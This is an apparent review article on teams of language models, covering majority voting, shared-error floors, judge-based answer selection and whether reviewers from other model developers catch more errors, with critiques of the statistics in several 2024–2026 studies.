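| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

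The first five sets are mathematics, from school level (GSM8K) to olympiads. MMLU-Pro is a broad exam with ten options per question.

The 20-point gain on AIME-2024 amounts to six problems. Consensus found the right answer whenever the pool contained one, so the two methods differed only on those six, and consensus was right on all of them. Liu gives a p-value of 0.001 from resampling the problems, while a plain sign test on six wins and no losses gives 0.016. Either way, the gain is unlikely to be luck, but six problems are too few to estimate its size precisely. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench is better supported. On GPQA, the gain was five questions and not statistically significant. When DeepSeek supplied the candidates instead of Qwen, consensus gained a significant 6.6 points on GPQA and nothing on AIME-2025.

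The gain may come from the other three models being better at mathematics than Qwen, rather than from their making different errors. Results from direct voting, without the pool, give some support for this. The four models together scored 70% on AIME-2024. The score fell to 50% without the Claude and Kimi members and rose to 77% when either Qwen or DeepSeek was removed.

Liu therefore also compared panels with the same average accuracy. Some panels had several answers from a single model, with results averaged over the four models, and others had one answer each from different models. On AIME-2024, a set of 30 problems, the mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. This is the study's cleanest test of mixing, and it found a large effect on only one of the three benchmarks.

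On average, combining models from different developers also reduced error correlation only slightly more than combining different-sized models from one developer. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for the panel from four developers. On three of the five question sets with such figures, the Qwen models' errors were less correlated than the mixed panel's.

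The GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores are suspiciously low. Guessing among GPQA's four options scores 25%, and models of this class normally do far better than 36%. Liu describes the grading as matching option letters, but the GPQA answers quoted in the study are numbers, units and phrases, and the published prompt doesn't mention options. Most likely, the models answered in free text and a strict comparison marked some correct answers wrong. The MMLU-Pro scores also suggest this, since on 51% of the questions none of Qwen's 12 attempts was marked correct. All the methods were graded the same way, so comparisons between them are still somewhat informative, but the absolute scores on these two sets are not.

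### The shared-error floor

Liu derives a formula for the shared-error floor, the limit that no vote can get past, in a panel of M models:

floor = s^M · ∏ⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model which errs gives the one common wrong answer. The product is the chance that all M models err. This assumes that questions vary in difficulty enough to produce the correlation ρ. The factor s^M is the chance that, when all M models err, they all give the common wrong answer.

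For three models with accuracy 0.7, correlation 0.5 and s = 0.5, k is 1. The first model errs with probability 0.3/1 = 0.30. The second errs with probability 1.3/2 = 0.65 if the first does, and the third errs with probability 2.3/3 = 0.77 if both of the others do. All three therefore err on 15% of questions, and multiplying by 0.5³ gives a floor of about 1.9%. If the errors were independent, the floor would be 0.3³ × 0.5³, or about 0.3%.

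The formula uses the same s for every question, so it can underestimate the floor. Suppose that half the questions contain a trap that catches every erring model, while on the other half wrong answers never coincide. The average s is still 0.5, but the floor is 7.5%, four times as high. Going from three models to five would lower it only to 5.3%, compared with 0.3% under a constant s. A widespread misconception is probably closer to such a trap than to a question where s is 0.5.

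Liu allowed for several common wrong answers in the actual predictions by replacing s^M with s₁^M + s₂^M + … and measuring each share. These predictions missed the observed floor by 0.9 percentage points on average. The largest miss was on OlympiadBench, where the formula gave 2.2% and the panel was unanimously wrong on 4.0%. Using the formula requires a few hundred questions with known answers to measure accuracy and correlation.

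Liu concludes that the floor is near zero in mathematics and noticeable in science. The observed floors of zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA fit this conclusion, but the 4.0% on OlympiadBench does not. The floor on MMLU-Pro was 14.3%, though the doubts about grading apply to this figure too. A unanimous answer was correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 92.5% on OlympiadBench and 76.9% on GPQA.

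Liu also examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed on an answer marked wrong:

- Two were grading errors. In one, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4".
- On an enthalpy of formation, all four gave 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key had the same quantity per gram.
- On an absorption line in astronomy, all four named the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, while the key had the cold atomic gas between the stars.
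- On a fluorination reaction, all four found the product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.
- On a particle accelerator, all four made the same modelling assumption and calculated 2,500 revolutions, against 3,536 in the key.

Liu counts the last four as real shared errors that arise from common conventions. Only the accelerator answer is clearly a false belief that another agent could build on. The other three look more like incomplete answers or answers in an unexpected form. If so, the true floor on GPQA would be below 3%, although the grader may have missed shared errors that the models worded differently.

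### When the best member beats the vote

A benchmark published in October 2026 was much less favourable to voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from a dozen developers on 305 four-option questions, without web access or other tools. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 74.6% for the average model. But four models beat the vote, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

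At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 agents guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore can't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but cannot extract it by voting. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is better evidence of shared error. This average may still overstate the problem, because a question that only one model missed would count as complete agreement if the average includes it.

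Unequal skill can sink a vote even when errors are independent. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, the best with accuracy 0.9 and the other two with 0.7. Their vote is right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best model alone. The vote gains where the best model is wrong and the other two are right, and loses where the best model is right and the other two are wrong. With accuracy p for the best model and q for each of the others, the vote comes out ahead only if

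(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)²

If the best model is right 90% of the time and the three models err independently, each of the two weaker models has to be right more than 75% of the time for a majority vote to beat the best model alone. If the weaker models share errors with each other, they need to be more accurate than that, because they outvote the best model more often.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, looked for the best five-model voting team among eight small open models. They tried all 56 combinations on half of their questions and tested the winner on the other half. It scored 83.2%, 22 points above its average member but below its strongest member, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 86.8%. They prompted the models to answer before reasoning, which probably widened the gap between members because only gpt-oss-20b and one other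 model reasoned first anyway. But a more even team, with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers, also scored below its best member, by 2.5 points.

Liu concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ greatly in skill, but defends it by arguing that one rarely knows in advance which model is strongest. That is a fair point for an unfamiliar task. For Colombian law, a small test would have identified the strongest model, since Gemini was significantly more accurate than every other model and the ranking changed little across areas of law.

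A team can average numerical estimates instead of voting on them, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If one agent guesses ten times too high and another ten times too low, their geometric mean is exactly right, while a vote could only pick a wrong number. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up directly. Averaging repeated answers from one model helped little, since most of its error was a bias that recurred in every answer. The combined estimate of the five similar-sized models was off by an average of 1.45 powers of ten (a factor of about 28), compared with 1.80 (a factor of about 63) for the best single model.

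When all the models in a team err in the same direction, their errors don't cancel, and the average is never better than the least wrong model's answer. All ten models in this part of the study erred in the same direction on 31.5% of the problems, or 19.1% after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed questions with implausible reference answers.

### Choosing the members

How much accuracy should a developer give up for the sake of difference? Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, chose teams of three from 11 open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they counted the practice questions that both got right (N₁₁), both got wrong (N₀₀), or only one got right (N₁₀ and N₀₁), and computed Yule's Q:

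Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

If two models are both right on 60 questions, both wrong on 20, and each right on 10 that the other gets wrong, Q is 0.85, a strong tendency to fail together. The score used to select teams adds the members' average accuracy, a bonus for low Q, and a bonus for spreading probability differently over the answer options. On a common scale, the weights were 1, 0.13 and 0.05, so accuracy counted far more than differences between members.

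On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the results with a trained combiner, which learns from practice questions how to weigh each member's probabilities, were:

| Method | Seven main benchmarks (% correct) | Six held-out benchmarks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, sampled three times | 71.9 | 64.5 |
| Three models chosen at random | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| Three models chosen for accuracy | 74.7 | 66.4 |
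| Three chosen for accuracy and difference | 75.5 | 66.7 |

In this study, a mixed team beat the best single model by almost three points on the main benchmarks when its members were among the most accurate available. A random team did no better than the best single model on those benchmarks and scored over three points lower on the held-out sets. Choosing members for difference as well as accuracy, rather than accuracy alone, added only 0.8 points on the main benchmarks and 0.3 on the held-out sets. Both methods picked the same team on four of the seven main benchmarks. The most accurate models also tended to be the most alike, so measuring difference helps mainly when it replaces a redundant strong model with one that is nearly as good.

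Two features of the set-up favoured the mixed teams. Each member gave a probability for every option, which holds more information than the single letters in the baseline's vote. The combiner could also learn to discount an unreliable member. A team of agents that exchange prose has neither advantage unless its developer builds it in.

### Discussion and the dispute over mixing

Team members that talk can correct each other, but they also lose some of the differences the developer chose them for. In 2024, Chen, Saha and Bansal reported in ReConcile that different models reasoned better when they sought consensus in a round-table discussion, though the models they tested are now obsolete.

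In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, and each agent wrote a new answer after reading all the answers from the layer before. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. AlpacaEval measures how often a model acting as judge prefers one answer to another, so the score is weak evidence about whether the system reaches fewer false conclusions.

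Two papers from 2025 appeared to disagree about whether mixing models helps. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the mix with several answers from one high-performing model, a method called Self-MoA. This did better than mixing on many popular benchmarks, particularly where the mixed models differed in quality. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues that debate is overvalued and that researchers must, in the words of its title, "embrace model heterogeneity".

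Some debates create variety by giving agents different instructions. In one, the prompt tells one agent to act as a critic and question the others' judgement, and another to act as a scientist. In AgentVerse, an agent first reads the question and assigns roles, then one solver and three critics debate. Such instructions can change what an agent attends to, but agents built on the same model can still share its misconceptions, whatever their roles.

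The two positions are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Replacing copies of one model with different models may well improve a debate, but the mixed team won't necessarily beat several answers from the best model in it. In Teng and colleagues' study, good mixed teams did better than the best single model, while random ones matched it or did worse. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* also identifies situations in which mixing may help, so its conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests.

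Neither work shows that discussion itself helps. In the Qwen debates described earlier, most of the gain came from answering twice, and results from Fortuna and Bertalanič fit this. Their single-model teams gained 26.5 points on GSM8K by revising their answers after reading one peer, and 26.6 points after reading 29. If peers' arguments caused the gain, more peers should have helped more, though the study did not test revision without peers.

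### A judge who picks one answer

A vote gives a weak member as much say as a strong one. A judge can ignore the weak member's answer and still use it on the occasions when it is the best. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, turn this into a simple model. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, O the quality the team would reach if it always picked the best one, and s the judge's skill, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. (These symbols are separate from those in the floor formula.) The expected quality of the chosen answer is

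Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M

If μ is the quality of the best single model, the mixed team wins only when the judge's skill exceeds

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

A weak member lowers M, so adding one helps the team only if it raises O enough and the judge is good enough to make use of the increase.

On the Colombian benchmark, Gemini alone scored 0.905, the average member 0.746, and the ideal choice 0.984. The majority vote scored 0.843, recovering 41% of the distance between the average member and the ideal choice. To beat Gemini alone, a judge would have had to recover more than 67% of that distance (the threshold s*). This is harder than it sounds, because some of the right answers counted in the ideal score were probably lucky guesses, with no better reasoning for a judge to notice.

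Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to ethics. They compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no improvement. Three models, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and a DeepSeek model, both picked the answers and judged the comparisons. The researchers then repeated the comparisons with two judges that had not helped pick the answers.

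| Team | How it settled on an answer | Win rate, same judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted on the answers | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One model blended them | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges picked one | 0.929 | 0.726 |

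The mixed team's advantage shrank by roughly two-thirds when judges other than its own selectors graded the result. The remaining advantage may partly reflect the judges' taste, because the win rate measures preference rather than correctness. The only baseline was Opus, so judges who liked GPT-5.4's style would produce a similar gain even if the team itself added nothing. Blending did badly with both sets of judges, which suggests that teams in which one agent merges everyone's contributions may do badly too.

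The last row suggests that a weak member can help, since Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model. The finding was exploratory, and the change also removed GPT-5.4 from the team, so it is unclear from this experiment whether adding Haiku or removing GPT-5.4 made the difference.

The model also assumes that copies of one system give a judge no better answer to choose. This was roughly true for Opus on these tasks, where the independent judges rated every comparison a tie. It was false for Qwen on competition mathematics, where the 12 candidates included a correct answer on 56.7% of problems, but the most frequent answer was correct on only 36.7%. The judge limited accuracy there. When Liu had Qwen score its own candidates from 0 to 10 and took the top one, accuracy was 30%, lower than the 36.7% from taking the most frequent answer.

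### When every member reads the same wrong report

The benchmarks gave each member the question directly, and the members' errors came from what they did or didn't know. In the research team, the error is in the input. If three analysis agents from different developers each receive the doubled file and the data agent's statement that the duplicates are gone, all three calculate the same wrong standard error, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is correct.

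Low error correlation on exam questions does not help here, because the shared cause lies outside the models. In the floor formula, accuracy on this question is close to 0 and the chance of giving the common wrong answer is close to 1, whichever models the developer buys. Averaging fails because every estimate is off in the same direction. A judge has no better answer to select, since all the candidates are equally wrong and O equals M. The Colombian benchmark includes a small example, in which two of the ten hardest questions concerned a 2014 resolution whose text the models had not received. Only one of the 15 models answered one of these questions correctly, and none answered the other correctly.

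Mixing models can still help before any agent writes a report, because disagreement between their answers can show which tasks need checking. Liu had the four models write programs for 164 coding tasks, ran the programs on the same test inputs, about 25 per task, and grouped those that produced identical outputs. The program chosen by vote was correct on 95.2% of the 147 tasks where all four models' programs behaved alike, but on only 52.9% of the 17 where they differed. Across all tasks, voting was correct 90.9% of the time, again less than the best single model's 93.3%.

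In the research team, agents from three developers could each clean the raw file with their own script and compare how many rows were left. A script that deleted nothing would stand out unless all three made the same mistake.

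## Does a reviewer from another developer catch more errors?

In many teams, one agent does the work and another, the *reviewer*, accepts or rejects the finished result. If the reviewer accepts a wrong result, the next agent receives the error marked as approved. The most important measure is therefore the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts. The share of correct answers it accepts also matters, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have a false acceptance rate of zero.

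Nearly all the experiments on this question score a reviewer's verdicts on separate benchmark items. Only one, on medical images, follows wrong answers through repeated rounds of review.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

Suppose the review agent in the research team reads the data agent's useless script and approves it. There are three possible causes:

- The reviewer is lenient and approves almost everything, whoever wrote it.
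- The error is hard to see, since the script runs without complaint.
- The reviewer would have made the same mistake, so the script looks right to it.

A team specifically needs a different kind of model only when the reviewer shares the mistake it is supposed to catch. If the reviewer is too lenient, the team needs a stricter one, which may come from the same developer. If the error is hard to see, the team needs a more capable reviewer or better evidence, such as row counts.

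If a strong model accepts more of its own errors than of a weak model's, its own errors may just be harder to spot, so comparing how a model treats its own work and other models' work isn't enough. To separate the causes, several reviewers have to judge the same wrong answers from several authors. A lenient reviewer will then accept errors from every author, and a hard-to-spot error will get past most reviewers. If reviewers tend to miss mistakes they would make themselves, they will accept more errors from the same model or a similar one than leniency and difficulty explain.

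### Reviewers within and across families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, logic, mathematics, science and common sense. One model, the solver, answered a problem. Another, the verifier, reasoned about the problem and the answer, then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

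Their main measure imagines a solver that keeps producing new answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer equals the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the solver's accuracy is *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

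verifier gain = precision − a

For a solver that is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones raises accuracy to 77%, a gain of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of wrong answers, the gain drops to 6 points. If it accepts 90% of them, the gain is zero, because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the improvement from resampling well.

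Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from their own family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Self-verification added almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models in the study, which came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, but accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often.

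Self-verification may add little when a model has already checked its work while solving the problem, because the second check mostly repeats the first. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were by turning each solution into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing two models' vectors for the same problems. They compared 24 pairs of models within families and 108 pairs across families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, the gain also fell clearly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong trend. Similarity therefore helps predict which wrong answers a verifier will accept,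 even after accounting for whether the two models share a family.

Verification also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Anyone can check a completed sudoku grid row by row, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

These results don't show that the benefit comes from using a reviewer from another developer. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, and did the same with the raw and fully trained versions of a model. DeepSeek built its R1 models of this size on Qwen and Llama. Many of the "cross-family" pairs were therefore related.

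Differences in solver accuracy also complicate the comparison. A strong model has little to gain from verifying its own answers because few of them are wrong, while the answers it verifies from other families come from solvers that are weaker on average. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, would raise accuracy among accepted answers by about 5 points for a solver with 90% accuracy and by 20 points for one with 40% accuracy. Weaker solvers may also make more obvious errors, which would lower the false acceptance rate across families. The average advantage of outside verifiers could therefore partly reflect whose work they were checking.

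### Leniency with authorship hidden

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these influences. They asked six small open models questions about medical images, such as scans and pathology slides, and collected 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. Each model then judged every wrong answer in a fresh context, without being told which model had written it. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the resulting 122,364 judgements was a mistake.

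The statistical model behind the results has one term for each possible cause:

log-odds of acceptance = reviewer's leniency + how acceptable the author's errors are + dataset effect + own-error effect

The own-error effect applies only when the reviewer and the author are the same model. Other terms account for differences between questions and between individual answers. The own-error effect, expressed as an odds ratio, is how many times higher the odds of acceptance are when a model judges its own wrong answer. A ratio of 1 would mean that models show no special leniency toward their own errors.

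| Reviewer | Odds ratio for own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

Odds ratios can make a difference in acceptance rates look larger than it is. If a reviewer accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, the odds of acceptance are 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of comparable errors of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%. General leniency was also a large problem. When the models reviewed their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

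A model might favour its own answers whether or not they are right. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. After adjustment, reviewers on average accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10.5 points. More than half of the leniency was therefore a general preference for answers like their own. The remaining 7.1 points were specific to errors, with an interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Much of this came from Gemma, and without it the other five models would average only 3.3 points.

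A model can favour answers like its own without recognising its own style. If it reviews an answer by solving the problem again, it will agree with whatever it would have answered itself, right or wrong. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the same model solve the question afresh, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in more than three-quarters of cases. This is good evidence that shared mistakes cause the preference, though style or other peculiarities of a model may contribute.

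The experiment compares each model with five others but doesn't compare model families. Gemma and MedGemma both come from Google, and the published ratios don't show whether either is also lenient towards the other's errors. The ratios therefore support using a different model as the reviewer, but they don't show whether it must come from a different developer. The models were also small, and Jin and colleagues found higher false acceptance on medical images than on general ones, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or other tasks.

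They also tracked wrong answers through a five-turn loop in which a model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review in its next attempt. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, after the model had accepted them at some point. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Because the model reviewed its own answers, the experiment shows how a mistaken approval can preserve an error, but not whether an outside reviewer would have corrected it. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a reviewer running on the same model can still help if it has new evidence or a narrower task.

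### When the outsider is weaker

A reviewer that makes different mistakes is of little use if it can't follow the work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hard2Verify*, using 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Three leading models of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 200 usable proofs and solutions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours judging each of the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong, including steps that depended on an earlier mistake.

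Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models judge the same steps. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. A model that accepts every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only 54.3%.

The weaker reviewers failed mainly by approving wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy and a second score, from which the following rates are calculated. Llama accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 10% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected about 44% of wrong steps, and Gemini about 79%. Reviewers that were better at solving such problems generally rejected more wrong steps, since a model that can't identify the error in a step tends to approve it.

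The ability of the model that wrote the solution mattered too. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all found errors most easily in the work of Claude, the weakest of the three, which got only four of 72 solutions fully correct. GPT-5 and Gemini both missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, and GPT-5 was better at catching its own. Since GPT-5 comes from another developer, at least part of the difficulty lay in Gemini's errors themselves rather than in leniency towards its own mistakes.

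Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from a different developer, would probably have missed more errors in GPT-5's proofs than GPT-5 itself would have. Claude rarely detected mistakes in the two stronger models' solutions.

Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about weaker reviewers. For most problems, each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they infer that a reviewer may not need to be as strong as the author. But this result doesn't show that a weak reviewer catches enough errors to be useful. A model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly and then approved all of them would also judge 60% correctly. If it rejected just one wrong step and no correct ones, it would judge more steps correctly than it had written.

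### An outside auditor on fixed evidence

The main evidence against choosing a reviewer by family comes from fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested every procedure on the same 300 claims with the same evidence. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. The evidence for each claim was a packet of short passages, usually eight, that mixed the fact-checkers' notes on that claim with notes on other claims. The models couldn't search for anything else.

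The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. In the dataset, 105 of the claims are labeled supported and 105 refuted, with 45 in each of the other two classes. A single judge read the packet and chose a verdict. For a vote of five, the same judge read the packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time.

The most elaborate procedure was a hearing with several roles:

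1. An advocate and a challenger each read the packet and propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that the quotations really occur in the packet.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or what it is supposed to show.
4. The program admits a quotation as a finding only if the auditor reads it in the same way as the agent that proposed it and no further rule blocks it.
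5. The program derives a verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the hearing abstains.

Pavlíček and colleagues call a verdict reached by a hearing a certificate. They also combined the hearing with a judge. A certificate replaced the judge's verdict, which stood if the hearing abstained.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters (9B and 27B below), Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. In the table, "decided" covers every verdict except "not enough information". A hearing that ends in abstention counts as "not enough information", so it can still be correct.

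| Procedure | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Claims decided | Decided verdicts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, Qwen 9B | 186 | 203 | 75 |
| Single judge, Qwen 27B | 156 | 146 | 81 |
| Single judge, Gemma | 157 | 159 | 76 |
| Single judge, Nemotron | 99 | 79 | 72 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77 |
| Hearing, Qwen 9B in all roles | 164 | 166 | 78 |
| Hearing, Qwen 27B in all roles | 156 | 153 | 79 |
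| Hearing, Qwen 9B with 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 79 |
| Hearing, Qwen 27B with 9B auditor | 161 | 156 | 81 |
| Hearing, Qwen 27B with Gemma auditor | 164 | 168 | 77 |
| Hearing, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma | 161 | 166 | 77 |

The 9B judge corrected by the 9B hearing gave 195 correct verdicts, almost the same as the vote of five, with a similar number of tokens. The hearings alone were right on 153 to 164 claims, because they abstained on almost half.

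In an earlier test with one Qwen model in every role, all 22 incorrect certificates were for claims that the single judge had also got wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore had good reason to predict that an auditor from another model family would break this pattern.

Contrary to the prediction, the Gemma auditor did not catch more errors than the Qwen auditor. With Gemma, 77% of certificates were correct, compared with 79% when Qwen 27B filled every role. Among claims that the 27B judge got wrong but the hearing decided, the hearing repeated a wrong decision or made a new wrong one on 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, the plausible range for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points fewer errors with Gemma to about 27 more. The test was therefore too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

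Error consistency, which corrects for accuracy as CAPA does, shows a difference in the same direction. Between the certificates and the 27B judge, it was 0.54 with the Gemma auditor and 0.43 with the Qwen auditor, though the intervals overlapped. The hearing and the judge reached the same wrong verdict on 22 claims with Gemma and 15 with Qwen. These cases are the closest equivalent here to a shared false belief, because every certificate gives a definite answer.

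As judges, Qwen 27B and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, the highest between any two different models. The two sizes of Qwen had an error consistency of 0.52, so in this comparison, changing the size of the model made their errors more independent than changing the developer did.

Most of the larger judges' errors were verdicts of "not enough information". Qwen 27B gave that verdict on 151 claims and was right on only 38. The other 113 make up four-fifths of its errors. One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while Qwen 27B and Gemma both found the evidence insufficient. Their agreement reflects a shared standard of proof, and it wouldn't put a false statement into a team's work.

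A hearing in effect added the auditor as a second judge, because the outcome depended largely on how strict the auditor was. Two hearings with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, compared with only 72% to 75% when the proposing model stayed the same and the auditor's size changed.

Correcting the 27B judge with an all-27B hearing raised its correct verdicts from 156 to 176. A hearing with the Gemma auditor raised them to 177, and one with the smaller Qwen auditor raised them to 186. The smaller Qwen auditor helped most because the judge tended to hesitate and this auditor was readier to decide. However, the 9B judge alone also scored 186 with far less computation, and the ten-verdict advantage over the all-27B hearing was just within the margin of uncertainty. When used to correct a judge, every kind of hearing also replaced 4% to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts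 with wrong ones.

A judge that decides readily risks doing so without relevant evidence. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the fact-checkers' notes on each claim and left only notes on other claims. The 9B judge still decided on 43 of 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The 9B hearing issued 38 certificates, which fell to 25 with the 27B auditor. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The all-9B hearing refuted it by quoting a note on an unrelated story about a prank website called React 365. The 27B auditor found that the quotation proved nothing about the claim.

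### Why the results differ

The studies that favour outside reviewers tested whether a model accepts a finished wrong answer. The auditor in the hearing instead read a quotation with the proposed conclusion hidden, so it had less opportunity to approve reasoning that resembled its own. The hearing may already have removed much of the leniency that an outside reviewer is meant to avoid.

The tests also produced different kinds of errors. On mathematics problems or medical images, a model goes wrong because it miscalculates, lacks knowledge or misreads the image. In the fact-checking test, the model was given the relevant passages, and many errors came from disagreement about how much evidence is enough. Developers may train models to similar standards of evidence even if the models' factual mistakes differ.

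Pavlíček and colleagues also ran only one direct test of an outside auditor, and its two models, Qwen and Gemma, turned out to be unusually alike, with an error consistency of 0.78. Lu and colleagues averaged over many pairs and found that outside verifiers helped less as the models became more similar, so their results would predict little benefit for this pair. The two studies are therefore compatible. Both suggest choosing a reviewer by how its errors differ from the author's on similar work, and Pavlíček and colleagues show that the developer's name can be a poor substitute for measuring that difference.

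The finding that the larger models did worse is less general. The study used prompts developed with the 9B model, switched off extended reasoning, and ran compressed versions of all the models. A prompt adjusted to the 27B model might have made it decide more often. The study also tested too few claims to detect differences smaller than about five to eight points in most comparisons.

### Review panels in a working system

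An outside reviewer in a working team has to find errors without raising too many mistaken objections. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that most reviewer objections were false alarms. About 28% of the findings by reviewers on a different model were correct, compared with about 25% for reviewers on the same model. These shares come from totals over groups of review sessions that differed in size and set-up, so the small difference means little.

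In *CMIP-Forge*, Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026) built a climate-research system in which a worker agent searches 6,581 publications, retrieves climate data, and writes and runs the analysis. A panel of reviewer agents from independent model families then receives the code, the figures and a record of each run. Each reviewer can accept the work, ask for a revision or reject it, and the worker continues until the panel approves.

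The reviewers rely on more than the worker's description. Before any code runs, a program looks for known mistakes, such as averaging over a map without allowing for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. It also flags code that fills a variable named after a climate model with random numbers. Each run automatically prints the minimum, mean, maximum and dimensions of the data, and the reviewers see these figures unaltered. The worker has instructions to reject any criticism that contradicts the printed figures, however authoritative it sounds.

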